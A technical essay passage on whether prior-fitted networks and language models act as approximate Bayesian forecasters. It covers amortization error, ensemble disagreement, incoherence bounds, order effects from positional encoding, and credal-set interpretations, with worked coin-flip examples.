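To measure amortization error, researchers need the exact answer or a close approximation. Neither is available for TabPFN's prior, because its simulator generates samples without a usable formula for the probability of a dataset. Earlier comparisons used small problems, and Hülskamp and colleagues note that the Monte Carlo reference used to evaluate the PFN in those comparisons did worse than the PFN itself.

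The researchers therefore designed a prior that is realistic but tractable. Each data source is a small neural network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 8 or 16 units, and weights drawn from a normal distribution. It outputs the probability of a "yes" label. The inputs are either independent normal values or columns from the simulator behind TabICL, a family of openly available PFNs for tables. The researchers trained PFNs from scratch on this prior, using the architecture of TabICL's second version, TabICLv2.

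The reference for each test problem pooled the results of 24 Markov chains, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. Adding chains beyond about 12 barely improved the reference. The tests covered 512 problems for each hidden-layer width, with between 4 and 4,096 rows of data.

The PFNs came very close to the reference, which still predicted slightly better. The gap appeared at different dataset sizes depending on how training table sizes were chosen. One version of training drew the number of rows uniformly between 16 and 4,608. Another drew it log-uniformly, which gives equal weight to each doubling in size. Tables with at most 100 rows make up about 2% of the training tables under uniform sampling and about a third under log-uniform sampling. The uniformly trained network deviated from the reference mainly on small datasets, and the log-uniformly trained one mainly on large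 datasets.

A few inputs accounted for most of the error. With 64 rows of data, the worst tenth of inputs contributed 60% to 66% of the total KL divergence, and with 1,024 rows or more they contributed over 80%. These inputs lay near the boundary between predicting "yes" and predicting "no". At 4,096 rows, the uniformly trained network's forecast fell outside the range of all 24 chains for more than a third of inputs. The chains also disagreed most near the boundary, so the network's error on a single input cannot be separated from the reference's error. In total, however, the network's error was several times larger than the reference's.

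A standard calibration check would have missed these errors, because both the network and the reference were almost perfectly calibrated when averaged over inputs. A forecaster can be neither overconfident nor underconfident on average and still differ noticeably from the posterior predictive on particular inputs.

Hülskamp and colleagues also multiplied the test inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3, which moved them into regions rarely covered in training. The exact answer is still well defined there, because in this prior the inputs carry no information about the source. With 64 or more rows, the gap grew with the multiplier. So a small average gap under the prior does not guarantee a small gap on unusual data.

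### Disagreement between trained copies

No reference exists for the priors behind production networks, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several copies of a network with the same settings but different random starting weights and different simulated data. If two copies make different predictions for the same dataset, at least one differs from the posterior predictive.

Training on more simulated datasets reduced the estimation error by a factor of 30 to 50, roughly at the predicted rate of 1/M. Disagreement fell quickly at first but levelled off after about 10,000 datasets. From there, the share of cases where two small TabICLv2 copies predicted different classes on real tables dropped only from 9.1% to 7.6%. Increasing the network size from 1.5 million to 9 million parameters reduced the share only from 7.5% to 5.9%. Because little estimation error was left, Hülskamp and colleagues attribute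 the remaining disagreement to optimization error, possibly together with some approximation error. They find it plausible that this error concentrates on inputs that are rare under the prior, which contribute little to the training loss.

Disagreement reveals only part of the error. For any set of copies,

average error of the copies = error of their averaged forecast + gain from averaging.

The shared error is the error of the averaged forecast, and the removable error is the amount by which averaging reduces the copies' average error. Suppose two copies forecast 0.60 and 0.72 after one head, where the exact answer is 2/3. Their average error is 0.0081 nats, but the averaged forecast of 0.66 has an error of only 0.0001, so nearly all the error is removable. If the copies instead forecast 0.60 and 0.62, their average error is similar, at 0.0071 nats, but the averaged forecast of 0.61 still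 has an error of 0.0069. These copies agree closely, but both forecasts are too low, so averaging removes little of their error. Comparing the log losses of the individual and averaged forecasts on simulated data gives an estimate of the removable error without the exact answer, but estimating the shared error requires that answer.

Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of independently trained copies of a network, improved predictions at every size that Hülskamp and colleagues tried. On real tables with 1,000 rows, the log score improved by 1.7% to 3.1% over the average copy. They also trained eight full-size TabICLv2 networks with 27.5 million parameters each. The ensemble beat its average copy on all 38 classification tables of the TabArena benchmark and the best single copy on 27 of them. On a larger collection of 170 tables, the gain was 0.8% after each of three training stages,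 although every copy improved from stage to stage. Most of the gain required separate training runs, since sampling different weights around a single trained solution added little.

Even when averaging reduces the error, it does not guarantee coherence, because a deep ensemble weights its members equally whatever the data. For example, one coherent forecaster might follow the uniform prior exactly, while another is certain that the coin lands heads with probability 0.9. Their average forecast of heads is 0.70 before any flips, about 0.783 after a head and about 0.617 after a tail. The expected forecast after one flip is therefore about 0.733, but coherence requires it to be 0.70. Bayes' rule would shift weight toward whichever forecaster better predicted the flip, giving about 0.817 after a head and 0.428 after a tail. Weighted by the initial probabilities of a head and a tail, these average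 to 0.70.

### How small error limits incoherence

A small enough error limits incoherence, even though nothing in the loss compares histories. The bound uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a coin flip, this is the difference between the two probabilities of heads. Incoherence here means the total variation distance between the network's current forecast for a target and its expected future forecast. The bound follows from replacing the exact model's parts with the network's, one at a time.

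1. Start with the exact model's current forecast. The exact model is coherent, so this equals its expected future forecast.
2. Replace the exact forecasts after each update with the network's. The expected future forecast moves by at most the average error after the update, weighted by the exact probabilities of the updates.
3. Replace those probabilities with the network's own. The result moves by at most the network's error in predicting the update, and it is now the network's expected future forecast.
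4. The network's current forecast differs from the exact one by the current error.

Adding up these distances gives

incoherence ≤ current error + error in predicting the update + average error after the update.

For the 0.70/0.36 coin, the first two errors on the right side of the bound are zero. The errors after the update are 0.033 and 0.027, which average 0.03. The incoherence is also 0.03, the difference between the expected future forecast of 0.53 and the current forecast of 0.50. The bound holds with equality because both updated forecasts are too high. With forecasts of 0.70 and 0.30, the average error would be slightly larger, at 0.033, but the errors would cancel, leaving no incoherence.

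The loss measures KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. For this coin, a KL divergence of 0.0021 nats allows an average error of up to 0.032, close to the actual 0.03. Because of the square root, a small training gap can leave visible incoherence, and cutting the KL divergence by a factor of 100 lowers the bound on incoherence by only a factor of 10. If each of the three errors has a KL divergence of 0.0001 nats, the bound still allows an incoherence of 0.021. The bound is looser for larger updates, because the KL divergence for a block of ten rows is the sum of ten one-row divergences, each averaged over the preceding rows.

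If the KL divergences behind all three errors go to zero, incoherence must too. But the amortization error is an average over datasets drawn from the prior, so it limits incoherence only on data typical of the prior. In the example with nearly fair coins, an average error of 0.0001 nats over 20-flip sequences would be compatible with an error of 21 nats after 20 heads in a row, so the average doesn't usefully limit the error in that case. Nor does it limit incoherence when an update makes the dataset larger than those used in training.

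### What incoherence reveals about error

The derivation assumes only that the exact model is coherent, so the bound holds for every coherent model. If a network has an incoherence of 0.03, its three errors add up to at least 0.03 relative to any of them. The incoherence can be computed from the network's forecasts alone, so this lower bound on the error requires no reference answer.

The limit does not determine which forecasts are wrong, because that depends on the coherent model used for comparison. Under the uniform prior, the coin network's forecasts after a head and after a tail are both slightly too high. Under the prior that gives heads a probability of 0.50 before any flips, 0.70 after a head and 0.30 after a tail, only the forecast after a tail is wrong. It is off by 0.06, which counts half because the first flip has a 0.50 chance of tails. A third coherent model lets the coin's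 bias change between flips, so that the second flip has a 0.53 chance of heads. This model agrees with the network's forecasts of 0.70 after a head and 0.36 after a tail, so the only error is the network's current forecast of 0.50 for the second flip. The total error is 0.03 in each case.

Measuring incoherence can also reveal errors that all the copies share. If every copy outputs 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36, the copies agree, but each has an incoherence of 0.03. Copies that follow different priors exactly would disagree but have no incoherence. Neither incoherence nor disagreement reveals when all the copies follow the same wrong prior.

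Estimates of total variation from a limited number of simulated updates are biased, so Reason and colleagues use a different distance, based on averages of chosen features of the forecasts. This distance is at most a known constant times the total variation, so it still gives a valid lower limit on the error, though it can miss differences that barely affect the features. In their experiments, measured incoherence fell as they refined an approximation, as one would expect from the upper bound.

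### Order dependence from positional encoding

Positional encoding, the component that marks each item's position, gives language models a source of incoherence that order-blind PFNs lack. The models need it to process text, but it allows their forecasts to change with the order of the examples, even when that order is irrelevant.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, isolated this effect by training small transformers on coin flips. Four designs used common positional encodings and a fifth used none. Without an encoding, reordering the past flips changed the forecasts only by rounding error, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁶. With an encoding, the variance was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, which is small but at least eight orders of magnitude above the rounding error.

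In another experiment, restarting the position count within each example in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, without changing its weights, reduced the variance due to order by a factor of about 21 on a task of predicting random symbols. The log loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a control task where the first example determined the right answer, the same change raised the log loss from 0.12 to 0.66. A general language model therefore has to handle both prompts where position information is a nuisance and prompts where it is essential.

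Pinsker's inequality also limits how much a model's forecasts can depend on the order of the examples if they stay close to the Bayesian forecast in every order. Chlon and colleagues show that the average squared total variation distance between forecasts from two random orders of the same examples is at most twice the average KL divergence from the Bayesian forecast.

Chlon and colleagues conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the positional encoding, not the transformer architecture. Their experiment supports this for the order of past flips, but removing the encoding does not ensure that the network gives the next two flips the same probability in either order. Averaged over orders, all five designs had a log loss 0.0017 to 0.0022 bits per flip above that of the exact rule (a bit is about 0.69 nats). The network without an encoding therefore had about as much error as the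 others, so its forecasts could ignore the order of past flips and still fit no prior.

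## First view: one prior plus error

On the first view, a PFN is a Bayesian forecaster whose answers come out slightly wrong. There is a single prior π, and for every dataset D the network's output is

q(y | D) = π(y | D) + e(y | D),

where π(y | D) is the posterior predictive and e(y | D) is an error that the analyst has to model. If π is the uniform prior, the network that gives heads 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36 fits no prior only because its errors after a head and after a tail do not balance.

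The main reason to describe a PFN this way is that, on datasets the training prior can generate, training has a unique target, the posterior predictive under that prior. If the description left out this prior, we would need another explanation for why the trained network comes so close to that target.

### The price of an error

Log loss supplies a second argument. Let b be a Bayesian reference and q the network. Along a sequence of observations, the network's total log loss exceeds the reference's by

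Σ log [b(yₜ | earlier data) / q(yₜ | earlier data)], summed over the observations yₜ.

If the reference generates the sequences, the average of each term given the preceding history is the KL divergence from b to q after that history, so the expected excess is the sum of these divergences over the sequence. Chlon and colleagues call the total log loss a code length because a forecaster who assigns probability p to a symbol can encode it in about −log₂ p bits.

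Over two flips, the coin network's errors add an average loss of 0.0021 nats, all of it from the second forecast. The fact that its predictions fit no prior adds no further loss. Earlier tests had shown that language models violate exchangeability and the martingale property. Chlon and colleagues accept that these results rule out exact Bayesian prediction, but argue that a violation affects predictive performance only through the KL divergence it adds, which may be small.

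They also separate out the error due to the order of the examples. If the reference ignores order, the identity for trained copies of a network also holds for orders, so the average KL divergence over orders equals the KL divergence of the averaged forecast plus the gain from averaging. For example, after one head and one tail, the one-fifth coin rule forecasts either 0.48 or 0.52, depending on which came first. These average to the exact forecast of 0.50, so all the error at this point comes from order.

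Chlon and colleagues measured the excess for two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Their reference forecast for coin flips was (h + 1/2)/(n + 1), which follows from a prior that favours strongly biased coins. Before scoring, they mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into each model's forecast, so that no outcome had a probability near zero. After 256 flips, the excess on the next forecast was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. With four symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022.

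The excess was larger when the smaller model continued a list of number pairs that followed a noisy straight line. It was 0.388 bits after 25 pairs and 0.131 after 100. With two inputs instead of one, it was still 0.318 bits after 100 examples.

The identity holds for any predictor, including a network with random weights, so it is not evidence for the view. The results support the view only if the measured excess is small and other descriptions fit less well. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a rule that has no prior and sets the probability of heads to the share of heads so far. After four flips, the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over orders, were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian reference than to this rule. The advantage fell to 0.002 bits after 64 flips and had vanished after 256, because by then the two references nearly coincide.

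This comparison is less demanding than it looks, because in 52% of the four-flip cases all the flips were the same. In those cases the share-of-heads rule gave the side that had not come up a probability of zero, or 0.5% after the mixing, and any forecaster who hedges will be far from that. The coin network with outputs 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36 would pass the same test after a single head, although no prior fits its forecasts.

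The regression comparison is more informative. Least squares and Bayesian regression predict the same average value, but the Bayesian forecast is wider where the data leave the line uncertain. After four pairs, the smaller model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the least-squares forecast in 95% of cases, by 0.65 bits on average, but it still differed from the Bayesian forecast by 0.77 bits.

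Chlon and colleagues also found that a linear readout of the models' activations recovered the number of flips and the number of heads almost perfectly. When they copied a small part of the activations from one prompt into another with different counts, the forecast moved about 88% of the way towards the first prompt's forecast. So the models use the counts that a Bayesian forecaster of coin flips would need, but an order-blind rule that fits no prior would need the same counts.

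### Incoherent probabilities as noisy reports

In *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978) applied the idea of a coherent forecaster behind incoherent numbers to people. They assume that a person has, in some sense, a set of coherent probabilities and makes errors in stating them. An investigator then estimates the coherent probabilities from the stated ones. They compare this to a surveyor adjusting measured angles and distances, which never quite satisfy plane geometry, until they do.

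The estimate concerns the person's opinion, which may be wrong about the world. In one example, somebody gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3. Reconciling the two numbers gives 0.65 for the event. But an undecided investigator who regards this person as a good judge would raise their own probability to 0.77, because the person is more likely to give such numbers when the event is true. Viewing a PFN as one prior plus error requires only the first calculation.

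Lindley and colleagues mostly use least squares. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and the investigator has no strong opinion in advance, the best estimates are the coherent values that minimize the sum of squared changes. One person gave probabilities for five possible causes of his own death that added up to 0.83. Least squares raises each by 0.034 so that they sum to 1.

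For the coin network, let p be the forecast probability of heads before any flips, a the forecast after a head, and b the forecast after a tail. Coherence requires p = pa + (1 − p)b.

1. With 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36, the right side is 0.53, so the gap is 0.03.
2. A small increase in a or in b widens the gap by half that increase. An increase in p narrows it by 0.66 of the increase, because the left side rises by the full amount and the right side by only a − b = 0.34 of it.
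3. The smallest changes that close the gap are proportional to these sensitivities. The factor is 0.03 / (0.66² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.032, so p rises by 0.021 while a and b each fall by 0.016.

The reconciled forecasts are about 0.521, 0.684 and 0.344. The sensitivities depend slightly on the forecasts, and repeating the calculation until the forecasts stop changing gives 0.521, 0.683 and 0.345. A decision maker could use these instead of the raw forecasts.

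Reconciliation changes the forecast before any flips the most, although it was the only one that matched the uniform prior exactly. The method has no information about which output is wrong, so it spreads the correction over all three. As a set, the forecasts still move closer to the uniform prior's, and the sum of squared errors falls from 0.0018 to 0.0009. When the coherence conditions are linear equations, least squares always brings the set of numbers closer to the true coherent ones, whatever those are.

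Assuming independent errors affects the claimed accuracy more than the reconciled values. Lindley and colleagues consider a person who directly judges the probability of an energy crisis to be 0.7, but also judges it to be 0.5 if a new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it does not, with even odds on the technology. The two conditional answers average to 0.65, and the reconciled value is 0.67. If the errors are independent, the reconciled value has three times the precision (one divided by the variance) of the direct answer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reconciled value is still 0.67, but its precision is only 50% higher than the direct answer's. A PFN produces all its outputs from one set of weights, so correlated errors are a serious possibility.

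### Averaging over orders

When the order of past observations should not matter but a language model's forecasts depend on it, averaging the forecasts over different orders removes part of the error. The average over every possible order cannot depend on the order of the past observations, and its log loss is never higher than the average log loss of the forecasts from the separate orders.

Ten examples can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so modelers sample a few orders. Chlon and colleagues used 16 orders of eight worked examples for 1,200 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Averaging the forecasts across orders lowered the log loss of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.7235 to 0.7212 but did not measurably change accuracy. Of the 359 questions the averaged forecast got wrong, the model got 319 wrong under every sampled order.

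The gain was larger when the prompt contained pieces of evidence in an arbitrary order. On 3,059 factual questions, it was 0.104 nats per token (a fragment of text) for the Qwen model, but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B, another open model. The effect of order varies widely between tasks and models.

Averaging over orders does not restore the martingale property. A history of one flip has only one order, so averaging leaves the outputs 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36 unchanged, and the gap of 0.03 remains. For the one-fifth rule, averaging creates a gap where there was none. Jayasekera and colleagues restrict the additional queries, which avoids the worst violations but does not correct the forecasts.

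A modeler could instead apply least squares after averaging, but doing so one history at a time gives inconsistent forecasts. For the one-fifth rule, the calculation after a head changes the forecasts 0.60, 0.68 and 0.50 to 0.606, 0.676 and 0.497. The calculation after a tail changes 0.40, 0.50 and 0.32 to 0.394, 0.503 and 0.324. The forecast for one head and one tail is in both calculations, and it becomes 0.497 in the first and 0.503 in the second. A prior allows only one value, so the modeler has to adjust the forecasts for all histories together. That is feasible for coin flips, but a table has far too many possible histories to list.

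### Which prior

So far, "the prior" in the equation has meant either the training prior or the prior whose predictions are closest to the network's outputs. These can differ for a PFN. For a language model, only the second is available, because nobody specified a prior for its training text.

Which prior is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. The table shows the coherent forecasts closest to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36 under four measures. The last two measures give each later forecast half weight, since the first flip is equally likely to be heads or tails.

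| Measure to minimize | Before any flips | After a head | After a tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | 0.521 | 0.684 | 0.344 |
| Sum of absolute changes | 0.545 | 0.700 | 0.360 |
| Average total variation distance | 0.500 | Any value from 0.640 to 0.700 | 1 minus the value after a head |
| Average KL divergence | 0.515 | 0.681 | 0.339 |

By average total variation distance, infinitely many priors, including the uniform prior, tie for closest at 0.03. By average KL divergence, which the training loss uses, the closest prior is one the network was not trained on. Its forecasts have a divergence of 0.0014 nats, compared with 0.0021 for the uniform prior.

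Even after the analyst has chosen a measure, three forecasts do not determine a prior. The reconciled values 0.521, 0.684 and 0.344 fix the coin's average bias and average squared bias, but many priors share both. One such prior puts all its weight on coins that never land heads and coins with a bias of 0.684, and after two heads it gives a probability of 0.684 for a third. Another puts all its weight on coins with a bias of 0.344 and coins that always land heads, and it gives a probability of 0.841 for a third head.

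Further histories narrow the choice of prior, but long ones help little because the two forecasts converge. After one head, the uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.667 and the reference of Chlon and colleagues gives 0.75. After 256 flips, the forecasts never differ by more than 0.002. In their data, the smaller Qwen model was 0.017 bits closer to their reference than to the uniform prior after four flips, and the difference had disappeared after 64. Longer histories can therefore show that the model's forecasts are close to Bayesian without showing which prior they follow.

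Another result suggests a real shift away from the experiment's prior. Chlon and colleagues gave the smaller model counts simulated from a prior with a concentration parameter of 2.0. For each sequence, they then searched for the concentration that best matched the model's predictions, and the median was 3.5. The model's average predictions still correlated at 0.92 with the exact ones. However, fitting a separate value to each sequence does not test whether one prior fits them all. Any score for how close a rule is to being implicitly Bayesian, such as the one Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose, also depends on the choice of measure and histories.

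### Better than the exact answer

Without the error, the network would predict better on average for data from the training prior, but not necessarily for other data. *A Research Question*, a short online note, gives an example in which each training sequence comes from a coin that lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3. The user then shows the network flips of a fair coin.

Exact Bayesian prediction does badly here. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them. After 400 fair flips, the difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of 20, and a difference of 20 gives odds of about a million to one. The exact forecast is therefore usually close to 1/3 or 2/3, and either gives an average loss of 0.752 nats per flip. A network that output 1/2 would have a loss of only 0.693. The training prior produces 400 flips with exactly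 200 heads about twice in a trillion sequences, so training barely constrains the network's output after such a history. The note leaves open what a trained network would do.

The identity for log loss also covers this case. If the data come from a distribution P, the network's expected excess loss over the reference is the KL divergence from P to the network's joint distribution minus the KL divergence from P to the reference's, which can be negative. Hülskamp and colleagues note that a network that generalizes beyond the prior can have a lower loss on tasks outside the prior than the closest source the prior contains. They cite Raventós and colleagues (2023) and Goddard and colleagues (2025) on such generalization.

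A defender of the view could reply that the network follows a broader prior than the one in the simulator. Suppose this prior gives 99% of its weight to the two training coins, as before, and 1% to a fair coin. Every sequence then has at least 99% of the probability it had under the training prior, so the broader prior adds at most 0.01 nats to the expected log loss of a whole training sequence of any length. On a sequence with 200 heads and 200 tails, the broader prior has a total log loss of 281.9 nats, compared with 300.8 for the training prior.

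Training can hardly distinguish these two priors, but the same output can be wrong under one and almost exactly right under the other. If the network predicts 1/2 for a fair coin when the training prior's answer is 2/3, its error is 0.167 under the training prior and almost zero under the broader one. The proof that the training target is unique establishes which prior applies to typical training data. It doesn't establish which applies to tables that no simulator produced, and users mostly apply PFNs to such tables.

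### When the error term explains everything

For any network and any prior, the opening equation holds if e(y | D) is defined as the network's output minus the posterior predictive. The view therefore has content only if the analyst restricts what errors are allowed before looking at the outputs they are meant to explain.

Lindley and colleagues discuss a related objection. Their investigator needs coherent probabilities for the errors, and a critic may ask why the investigator should be coherent when the person is not. They answer that reconciling the investigator's own probabilities would require another investigator, and so on without end, so coherence must be assumed somewhere. They also want the investigator to settle the error model once and use it for every problem. They concede that this is more trouble than adjusting the numbers by hand if there is only one problem.

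An error model that is fixed in advance can fail to fit the forecasts. If the coin network's three errors are independent with a standard deviation of σ, the gap between its current and expected future forecasts has a standard deviation of about 0.97σ. A gap of 0.03 is unremarkable if σ = 0.03. If σ = 0.005, the same gap is about six standard deviations from zero, and an analyst who had committed to that value would have to give up the model. An analyst who chooses σ after seeing the gap can always make it large enough to fit.

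Lindley and colleagues point out that nobody can measure a person's probability repeatedly, because the person remembers earlier answers. Running a PFN again on the same input returns the same output, so it gives no information about σ either. Training new copies does provide new measurements, but only of the removable error, not the shared error. Whether the errors also behave like independent noise has to be measured.

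The version with the closest prior needs a further safeguard because the analyst derives that prior from the network's outputs. The analyst can fit the prior to some histories and test it on others. For example, the coin network's reconciled forecasts match a prior with density proportional to θ^0.01 (1 − θ)^−0.07, which is nearly uniform. Under this prior, the network should give heads a probability of about 0.76 after two heads. If the output is 0.50 instead, no other prior with the same first three forecasts can account for it, since they all give at least 0.684.

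## Second view: a hidden set of priors

The one-fifth coin rule forecasts 0.48 or 0.52 after one head and one tail, depending on their order. The network with the outputs 0.50, 0.70 and 0.36 directly gives the second flip a 0.50 chance of heads, but averaging its forecasts after each possible first flip gives 0.53. Two trained copies of a network may forecast 0.60 and 0.72 after the same head. If there is one prior plus error, at most one answer in each pair can be right. On the second view, the answers differ because the network's probabilities are imprecise, not because of an error. The range of answers shows how imprecise they are, and the priors compatible with that range form a hidden credal set.

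### The case for a set

A single probability does not show how much information it is based on. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat the example of a weather forecaster who may be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate from very little data. They call uncertainty epistemic if more information could in principle reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from irreducible randomness.

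*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (Caprio, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) argues that anyone who picks a single prior and a single model of the data implicitly claims perfect knowledge of both. Picking a single prior is difficult in practice for language models, because nobody specified one and the prior that comes closest to matching the model's predictions depends on how the analyst measures distance. Using a set of priors would avoid having to pick one.

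The statistician Peter Walley worked out the standard theory of such sets in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains his theory through prices. If a ticket pays 1 when the next flip lands heads, the lower probability of heads is the highest price at which a person would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. Between these prices, the person may be undecided. If the person has a single probability for heads, the two prices are equal.

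If the opinion is a credal set, the lower probability is the smallest that any member gives, and the upper probability is the largest. With the uniform prior and 6θ(1 − θ) as members, the person buys at 0.60 or less after one head, sells at 0.667 or more, and does neither at 0.63. No combination of these trades can guarantee a loss. Each trade has an expected value of at least zero under every member, so the total does too, whereas a guaranteed loss would have a negative expected value. A forecaster can therefore be rational in this sense without having a single prior.

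### Sets that a designer builds

Machine-learning researchers already build networks that output credal sets. Caprio and colleagues start with a short list of priors over a network's weights and a short list of models for the data, and include all mixtures of the items on each list. They then update each combination by Bayes' rule, using variational inference as an approximation. Although there are infinitely many combinations, they only have to compute the updates for the listed items, because the rest are mixtures of these. Caprio and colleagues report better results than with an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian neural networks, both in predicting motion for self-driving cars and in modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas.

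Other methods start from predictions instead of priors. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which the lower probability of a class is the smallest probability that any of several trained predictors gives it. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) covers credal versions of deep ensembles and a network that assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, which then determine a credal set.

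In *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (Wang and Chau, 2026), the imprecision is in the labels. A label such as "at least 70% probability of cat" allows many distributions over the classes. The network has two output layers on a shared base. One is trained to minimize the loss under the least favourable distribution that the label allows, and the other under the most favourable. The forecast is the set of all mixtures of the two outputs, and its width is the total variation distance between those two outputs.

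In the methods of Caprio and colleagues and of Wang and Chau, the designer can identify the source of the imprecision, which is either a choice among priors or a label that leaves something open. A PFN trained on the uniform prior has no such source, because every copy trains towards the same forecast of 2/3 after one head. Perfectly trained copies would all agree after a single flip, even though it would still be unclear which prior suits the coin. Wang and Chau similarly argue that repeated fitting in deep ensembles shows how much the fitted models vary, but does not by itself recover alternatives that the designer discarded when fixing the training targets.

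So the success of designed sets of priors is not evidence that an ordinary network contains one. Anyone who claims to have found such a set inside a trained network has to show that the network's forecasts behave like those of a set.

### Why the forecasts leave the set empty

The simplest approach is to treat each forecast as a price for both buying and selling a ticket, and to look for priors that agree with all the prices. No prior agrees with all of the coin network's prices, and they guarantee a loss. The table shows the results of making four trades at those prices. The ticket on the first flip pays 0.34 if it wins, and the others pay 1.

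| Trade | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell heads on the second flip at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Buy heads on the second flip at 0.70, void if the first is tails | +0.30 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy heads on the second flip at 0.36, void if the first is heads | 0 | 0 | +0.64 | −0.36 |
| Buy heads on the first flip at 0.50 | +0.17 | +0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
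| Total | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

This is a sure loss, meaning that the forecaster loses money on the set of bets whatever happens, despite having priced each bet as fair. The loss equals the gap between the direct forecast of 0.50 and the expected future forecast of 0.53.

Walley's theorem, in the form given in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018), is that a finite list of acceptable bets avoids sure loss if and only if at least one probability distribution gives every bet a non-negative expected value. The credal set consists of all such distributions. The four trades together lose 0.03 in every case, so their total has a negative expected value under any distribution, and the credal set is empty.

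Prices that avoid sure loss can be extended to bets that nobody has priced. Walley's natural extension takes the lowest and highest expected values that any compatible distribution gives to the new bet. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses it in machine learning to derive a full credal set from lower probabilities for some events. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* (2018) states that the extended prices are finite if and only if the original ones avoid sure loss. The four trades show how prices that fail this condition lead to unlimited ones. Someone who would make those trades at a thousand times the stakes accepts a certain loss of 30. Paying 20 for a ticket that pays at most 1 loses no more than 20, so the same person is committed to paying 20 and, by the same argument at larger stakes, any other price.

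Reading the forecasts as buying prices only does not help a PFN, because its probabilities always add up to 1. Buying tails at 0.30 is the same trade as selling heads at 0.70, so a PFN's buying prices already imply its selling prices. This reading does work for some incoherent numbers. In the example of Lindley and colleagues, the man's probabilities for five causes of death add up to 0.83. If he only buys at these prices, he avoids sure loss, and the missing 0.17 is probability that he has not assigned.

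### Widening the forecasts

A credal reading therefore has to replace the forecasts with intervals. Using the range over routes as the interval still leaves the set of priors empty. For a flip with no history, that range runs from 0.50 to 0.53, but a prior over coins that gives 0.70 after a head and 0.36 after a tail must give 0.36 / (0.30 + 0.36), or about 0.545, for that first flip. A single prior has to fit all the ranges at once, so giving each forecast its own range is not enough.

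Suppose instead that each of the three forecasts may change by up to e in either direction. We can find in three steps the smallest e for which some prior fits the adjusted forecasts.

1. The coherence condition is again p = pa + (1 − p)b, for the forecasts before any flips (p), after a head (a) and after a tail (b). Its right side is too large by 0.03.
2. The gap closes fastest if p rises by e while a and b each fall by e. Substituting these values leaves a gap of 0.03 − 1.66e.
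3. The gap reaches zero at e = 0.03 / 1.66, or about 0.018. The forecasts are then 0.518, 0.682 and 0.342, and there are priors over coins that produce them.

With e = 0.01, the best attempt is 0.51, 0.69 and 0.35. The expected future forecast is then 0.523 instead of 0.51, so no prior fits.

At e = 0.018, only one combination of the three forecasts remains. The interval has width, but the compatible priors all give these same forecasts, so the forecasts are not imprecise. Like least squares in the first view, the calculation has found the nearest coherent forecasts, but here distance is the largest change to any one number.

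The analyst gets real ranges only by widening the intervals further. With e = 0.02, the forecast before any flips may lie anywhere from 0.48 to 0.52, but the compatible priors give only forecasts from 0.515 to 0.52. Natural extension would tighten the interval to that part, which excludes 0.50, the network's own output. No compatible prior gives 0.50 until e reaches 0.03, and the uniform prior, which the network trained on, becomes compatible only at 0.033. The three outputs give no reason to prefer one of these values of e over another. A defender of this view would have to choose e in advance or derive it from other measurements, as a defender of the first view must do for its error term.

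### Sets that measure incoherence

Sets of coherent probabilities also appear in work on incoherent forecasters, but with another meaning. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence*, measure the incoherence of a bookie's prices by the sure loss a gambler can force on the bookie. They divide this loss by a measure of how much money is involved, because doubling all stakes doubles the loss without making the prices more incoherent.

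Suppose the man with the five causes of death sells tickets at his prices. The gambler buys all five for 0.83 and collects 1, for a certain profit of 0.17. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) compares several ways to express such a profit as a rate. Here the profit is about 0.20 per unit the gambler pays, about 0.04 per unit the seller must set aside to cover possible losses, and 0.034 per unit of total stakes, with five tickets of 1 each.

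The last rate equals the amount by which each of the five probabilities has to rise for them to add up to 1. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that for forecasts without conditions, the smallest e that makes a set of numbers coherent always equals the largest sure loss per unit of total stakes. When a forecast applies only after a particular result, the equality holds if each change is weighted by the probability of that result.

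The four trades on the coin have total stakes of 3.34, so the sure loss is about 0.009 per unit staked. This is half the widening of 0.018, partly because of the weighting and partly because the trades price the two flips separately, whereas a prior over fixed coins must give both flips the same probability of heads. If the two probabilities may differ, plain widening succeeds at e = 0.013, but gives a coin that drifts towards heads. The widening of 0.018 therefore measures the distance to a prior over fixed coins rather than the exposure to sure loss, which is the rate of 0.009.

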